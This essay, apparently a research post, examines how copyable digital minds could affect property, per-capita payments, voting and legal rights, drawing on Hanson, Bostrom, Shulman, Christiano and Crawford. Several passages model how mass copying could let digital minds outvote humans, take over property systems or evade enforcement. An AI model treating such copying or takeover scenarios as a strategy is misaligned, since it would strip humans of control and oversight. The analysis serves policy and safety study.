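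He expected values to change along with wages. The most common uploads would be those who value life even when it is hard or short. They would also accept risks that others refuse, because losing a copy would seem to them like forgetting a party after drinking too much. A critic at Econlib (2016) asked why employers wouldn't just copy the humblest workaholics, who are content to serve. If employers did, the most common uploads might also be the least interested in owning anything.

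Workers paid only their running costs can't save, so they don't become rich even if they fill the labour market. The gains from cheap labour go to lenders and the owners of hardware and energy. Hanson thought that people with a broad mix of investments could stop working and still grow richer. He also expected those who avoided copying to become a declining fraction of both population and wealth, but he was describing a growing economy. Once every resource has an owner, a group can become a smaller fraction of the population without losing any of its share of wealth.

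### When wealth belongs to a lineage

A lineage is an original mind and all its copies. Suppose the saver owns one star, the consumer owns 99, and a lineage can use only what it already owns. If the saver makes a million copies of itself, each has a millionth of a star and the consumer still has 99.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways of losing to a fitter competitor. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom calls even the second outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But that argument concerns resources nobody has claimed yet. After saturation, if each lineage's property is secure, slower copying reduces a lineage's share of the population but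 not its share of wealth.

In Hanson's account, uploads who make copies just because they like having them become more numerous at first, but in the long run they fall behind in both wealth and numbers to lineages that copy only when a copy earns a good return. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy also fall behind while there are still profitable jobs to fill.

The rule protects owners but not workers. A human lawyer with no investments loses her income when copies of digital agents fill the profession, even if nobody takes her property.

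The rule that each copy must provide for its own copies also has to apply inside the lineage. Suppose a star passes to two copies, and one of them makes 98 more. If the lineage divides the star equally among its members, the branch that made more copies gets 99% of it. If each copy has to provide for its own copies, the two branches keep half each. Equal division therefore restores the advantage of copying within the lineage.

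Outsiders can also bear the cost through debt, because copies that start with loans may fail to repay their lenders. Hanson suggests lending to the whole family of copies, or refusing a loan to any upload if another member of its family has deliberately defaulted.

It may be hard to say where a lineage ends. Bostrom describes uploads that rent separate modules for arithmetic, language and even personal decisions, and that connect parts of different minds. A mind assembled from ten lineages doesn't clearly belong to any of them. A pirate with one stolen copy could also make millions more, and if each could claim part of the lineage's wealth, the rightful owners would lose most of it. It would be simpler to record who owns what each time someone makes a copy, as a company records its shareholders, than to decide later who is related to whom.

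### When votes or payments go to each head

If every agent receives an equal payment, digital agents can take income from others by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, often proposed as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, copying must push the payment down towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which could be far less than a human needs. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit would be no better for humans, because the same sum might buy one day of human life or a year of digital life.

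Suppose a government divides a fixed sum equally among humans and digital minds, starting with 8 billion humans who each get $100,000 a year. If a digital mind costs $100 a year to run, each new copy brings in more than it costs until everyone's payment has fallen to $100. By then there are 8 trillion recipients, and humans get 0.1% of the money. A single digital mind could reach that number in 43 doublings. Bostrom thinks an upload population might double within days or less, and at one doubling a day this would take about six weeks. In practice, the copies would have to wait for new hardware or displace other software from existing machines.

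If the government pays for this by taxing wealth itself, ownership shifts too. Suppose it takes 2% of everyone's wealth each year and divides it equally among all individuals, human and digital, after copying has reduced humans to 0.1% of the population. Humans who start with 99% of wealth and never spend more than their income would own only half of all wealth after about 34 years, and their share would keep falling towards 0.1%.

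Votes matter even more, because voters can change the rules of property. One digital mind would need about 33 doublings to match the number of humans alive today. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds became the majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control both public payments and the property system. Each lineage's property would then be secure only as long as the digital majority supported it.

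Humans could respond by making voters of their own. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the human share, although they ask whether it is acceptable to design someone's consent in advance. If each side can make supporters, the side willing and able to pay for the most wins elections, and voting power becomes roughly proportional to the number of computers each side uses to run voters. Humans who owned 99% of everything could win such a contest, but only by spending heavily on hardware for voters.

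A cap on inequality can have the same effect as equal payments. Trammell and Patel remark that if policymakers permanently limited the ratio of the highest income to the median, the future might belong to those with the highest birth rates. At present, parents with more children leave each child a smaller inheritance and can spend less on each one's education. A cap removes much of that disadvantage by preventing small families from becoming ever richer per person.

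For example, suppose nobody may receive more than ten times the median income, and a fast-copying lineage makes up 99.9% of the population. The median income then belongs to a member of that lineage. Everyone else combined can receive at most about 2% of total income, whatever they owned before.

### Would the law count each copy?

Recent proposals for legal rights differ on whether they would give AI systems any per-capita claim. Salib and Goldstein propose property and contract rights, which corporations already have without being able to vote in public elections. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes similar rights on the grounds that they would improve economic outcomes. Under such rights, a new copy owns only what it earns or is given.

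Forethought sees a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. But it warns that some rights could give digital people more legitimate power, which would make a gradual or sudden takeover easier.

Other work points towards fuller membership of society for AIs. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that the reasons for considering AI personhood favour the kind with fundamental rights, rather than the kind corporations have. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She must live under laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or make contracts on her own, which the paper treats as wrongful disenfranchisement. Giving Emma the vote would hardly affect anyone else unless she were copied many times, say a billion, and each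 copy could vote too.

In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system wouldn't need feelings to be a person. Following John Rawls, they think a person must be capable of having a sense of justice and of forming and pursuing an idea of a good life. They don't think today's systems have these capacities, but they argue that a system that did would be entitled to political rights and to equal consideration when society distributes basic goods.

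But they hesitate to give artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans, partly because the two differ so much in identity and in what they need to survive. They also doubt that a copy lasting only a few minutes could be a person, since Rawls's capacities belong to someone who exercises them over a complete life. That would exclude the shortest-lived copies from a head count, though a lineage could gain votes by keeping its copies running longer.

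*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now. Without legal personality, copies could not claim votes or payments directly, but they could still work for an owner who had both.

### When numbers help to take or defend property

If owners have to defend their claims, copying matters mainly through how much it adds to each side's effort in the contest. A lineage can't run more copies than its energy supply allows, so its numbers still depend on its wealth. If its copies use only the energy they need to run, it has more left for fighting, lobbying or breaking into computers, which is the usual advantage of a saver over a heavier consumer.

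Digital populations may also make conquest more profitable. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that killing a country's people destroys much of what it could produce, but an attacker who replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware intact can take over its production. Copies may also be willing to die for a shared goal, so punishing individuals wouldn't deter them. Legal deterrence might require threatening the goal itself or whoever made the copies.

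Bostrom expects minds that spend time on love, art and friendship to lose property on balance to those that only compete, through theft or laws that favour the competitors. But he thinks the less competitive minds might still survive. Wars might not set one type against the other, and advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance. Some of the less competitive minds could then join the eventual winners before the outcome was clear, and their allies could not betray them afterwards.

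To keep the peace, Hanson advises letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. He thinks revolts are more likely from groups that society keeps apart. Short people, for example, don't rise up against tall people, partly because they have tall friends.

### Rules that could limit copying

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a digital mind might have to post a bond large enough to support it, or get a permit under a quota. At 2% interest, a mind that costs $100 a year to run would need a bond of $5,000. The bond would keep new copies from depending on public support, but they would still dilute any payment made to everyone regardless of need.

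Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a voter made 999 copies, each of the 1,000 would have a thousandth of a vote. They add that governments might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them. Hanson suggests that large families of copies could have their own representatives in legislatures.

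Shulman and Bostrom test fairness by asking whether people would accept the same rule for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would probably restrict the machine's use. This is a good argument for restricting whoever decides to make copies, but a less convincing one for restricting the copies. A copy that had lived for two centuries and become quite a different person might reasonably object to having a thousandth of a vote because of someone else's decision.

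Hanson would rather tax copies than forbid them, and give the proceeds to people who lose from the change. He acknowledges that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

Any of these rules would be hard to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor even privately owned computers if they could run digital minds. They suggest a digital inspector that reports whether it found a crime and then forgets everything else it saw.

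Bostrom argues that no single country could control this kind of evolution for long, because rivals that put competition first would outperform it. He concludes that control requires a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government or even a shared moral code, if the code included a means of enforcement. He acknowledges that it could also become a permanent global tyranny. His conclusion looks too strong for a world where every resource has an owner and borders are secure, because a country that limited copying would keep the stars it owned even if its population became smaller than its neighbours'.

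Error-correcting codes can preserve values by keeping copies identical, as in Shulman's plan for interstellar probes, but they don't stop one type of mind from replacing another. Bostrom points out that some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to compete. Their descendants could take over without any copying errors. Minds can also change as they learn or combine modules in new ways. Bostrom suggests giving a trusted earlier copy the power to reverse such changes, which could protect a lineage from drifting but not from rivals that were already more competitive.

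### Does selection favour patience?

Copying would be less worrying for people who care about the long run if, as Christiano claimed in 2013, natural selection favours patience. He argued that selection need not favour any particular values among agents who plan well. Suppose one agent wants the universe to be full of happy people and another wants it full of copies of itself. If the first agent is patient, it can, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, make as many copies as its rival while that is useful and pursue happiness later. The two then have the same rate f in the replicator equation, so neither's share grows relative to the other's.

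He expected this to hold better for machines than it has for animals, which rarely plan for distant goals.

Crawford provisionally accepts the argument and adds fanatics, who may care just as much about the future but want something terrible. In one example, people who roughly share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. A fanatical group starts at 0.2% and spreads at a rate of 1.8, and everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The first group grows to just over 20% of the population after about eight steps, then shrinks as the fanatics take over.

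However, occasional bursts of growth are not enough for fanatics to outgrow a steadier rival. In another of Crawford's examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8, so each group averages 0.92. A group that spreads steadily at 1.5 outgrows them all, even though one of them is always spreading faster.

The example of one fanatical group weakens Christiano's hope that the future will be good more than it weakens his claim about patience, since the group's members are patient too. Crawford also objects to the claim about patience itself. People who care about the long run may hesitate to act drastically because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict and how wrong their own values might be. People with short-term aims may not hesitate, and they can still change the distant future. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's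 decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

Nobody has measured these rates, and Crawford concludes only that the outcome is deeply uncertain. How much an owner loses by hesitating depends largely on the ownership rule. If wealth belongs to lineages and property is secure, a cautious owner can think for a thousand years and still have its stars. If others can outvote it or seize its property, it may lose them sooner.

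Whether reckless copying can succeed also depends on the ownership rule. Hanson expects reckless copiers to fail eventually because they waste their wealth, whereas Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would favour whatever reproduces best in the very short run. Hanson's reasoning works if each lineage has to live on what it owns. But if each copy gets a vote, a reckless lineage only needs to stay solvent until it wins an election, and if it doubled every day it could outnumber humanity in about a month.
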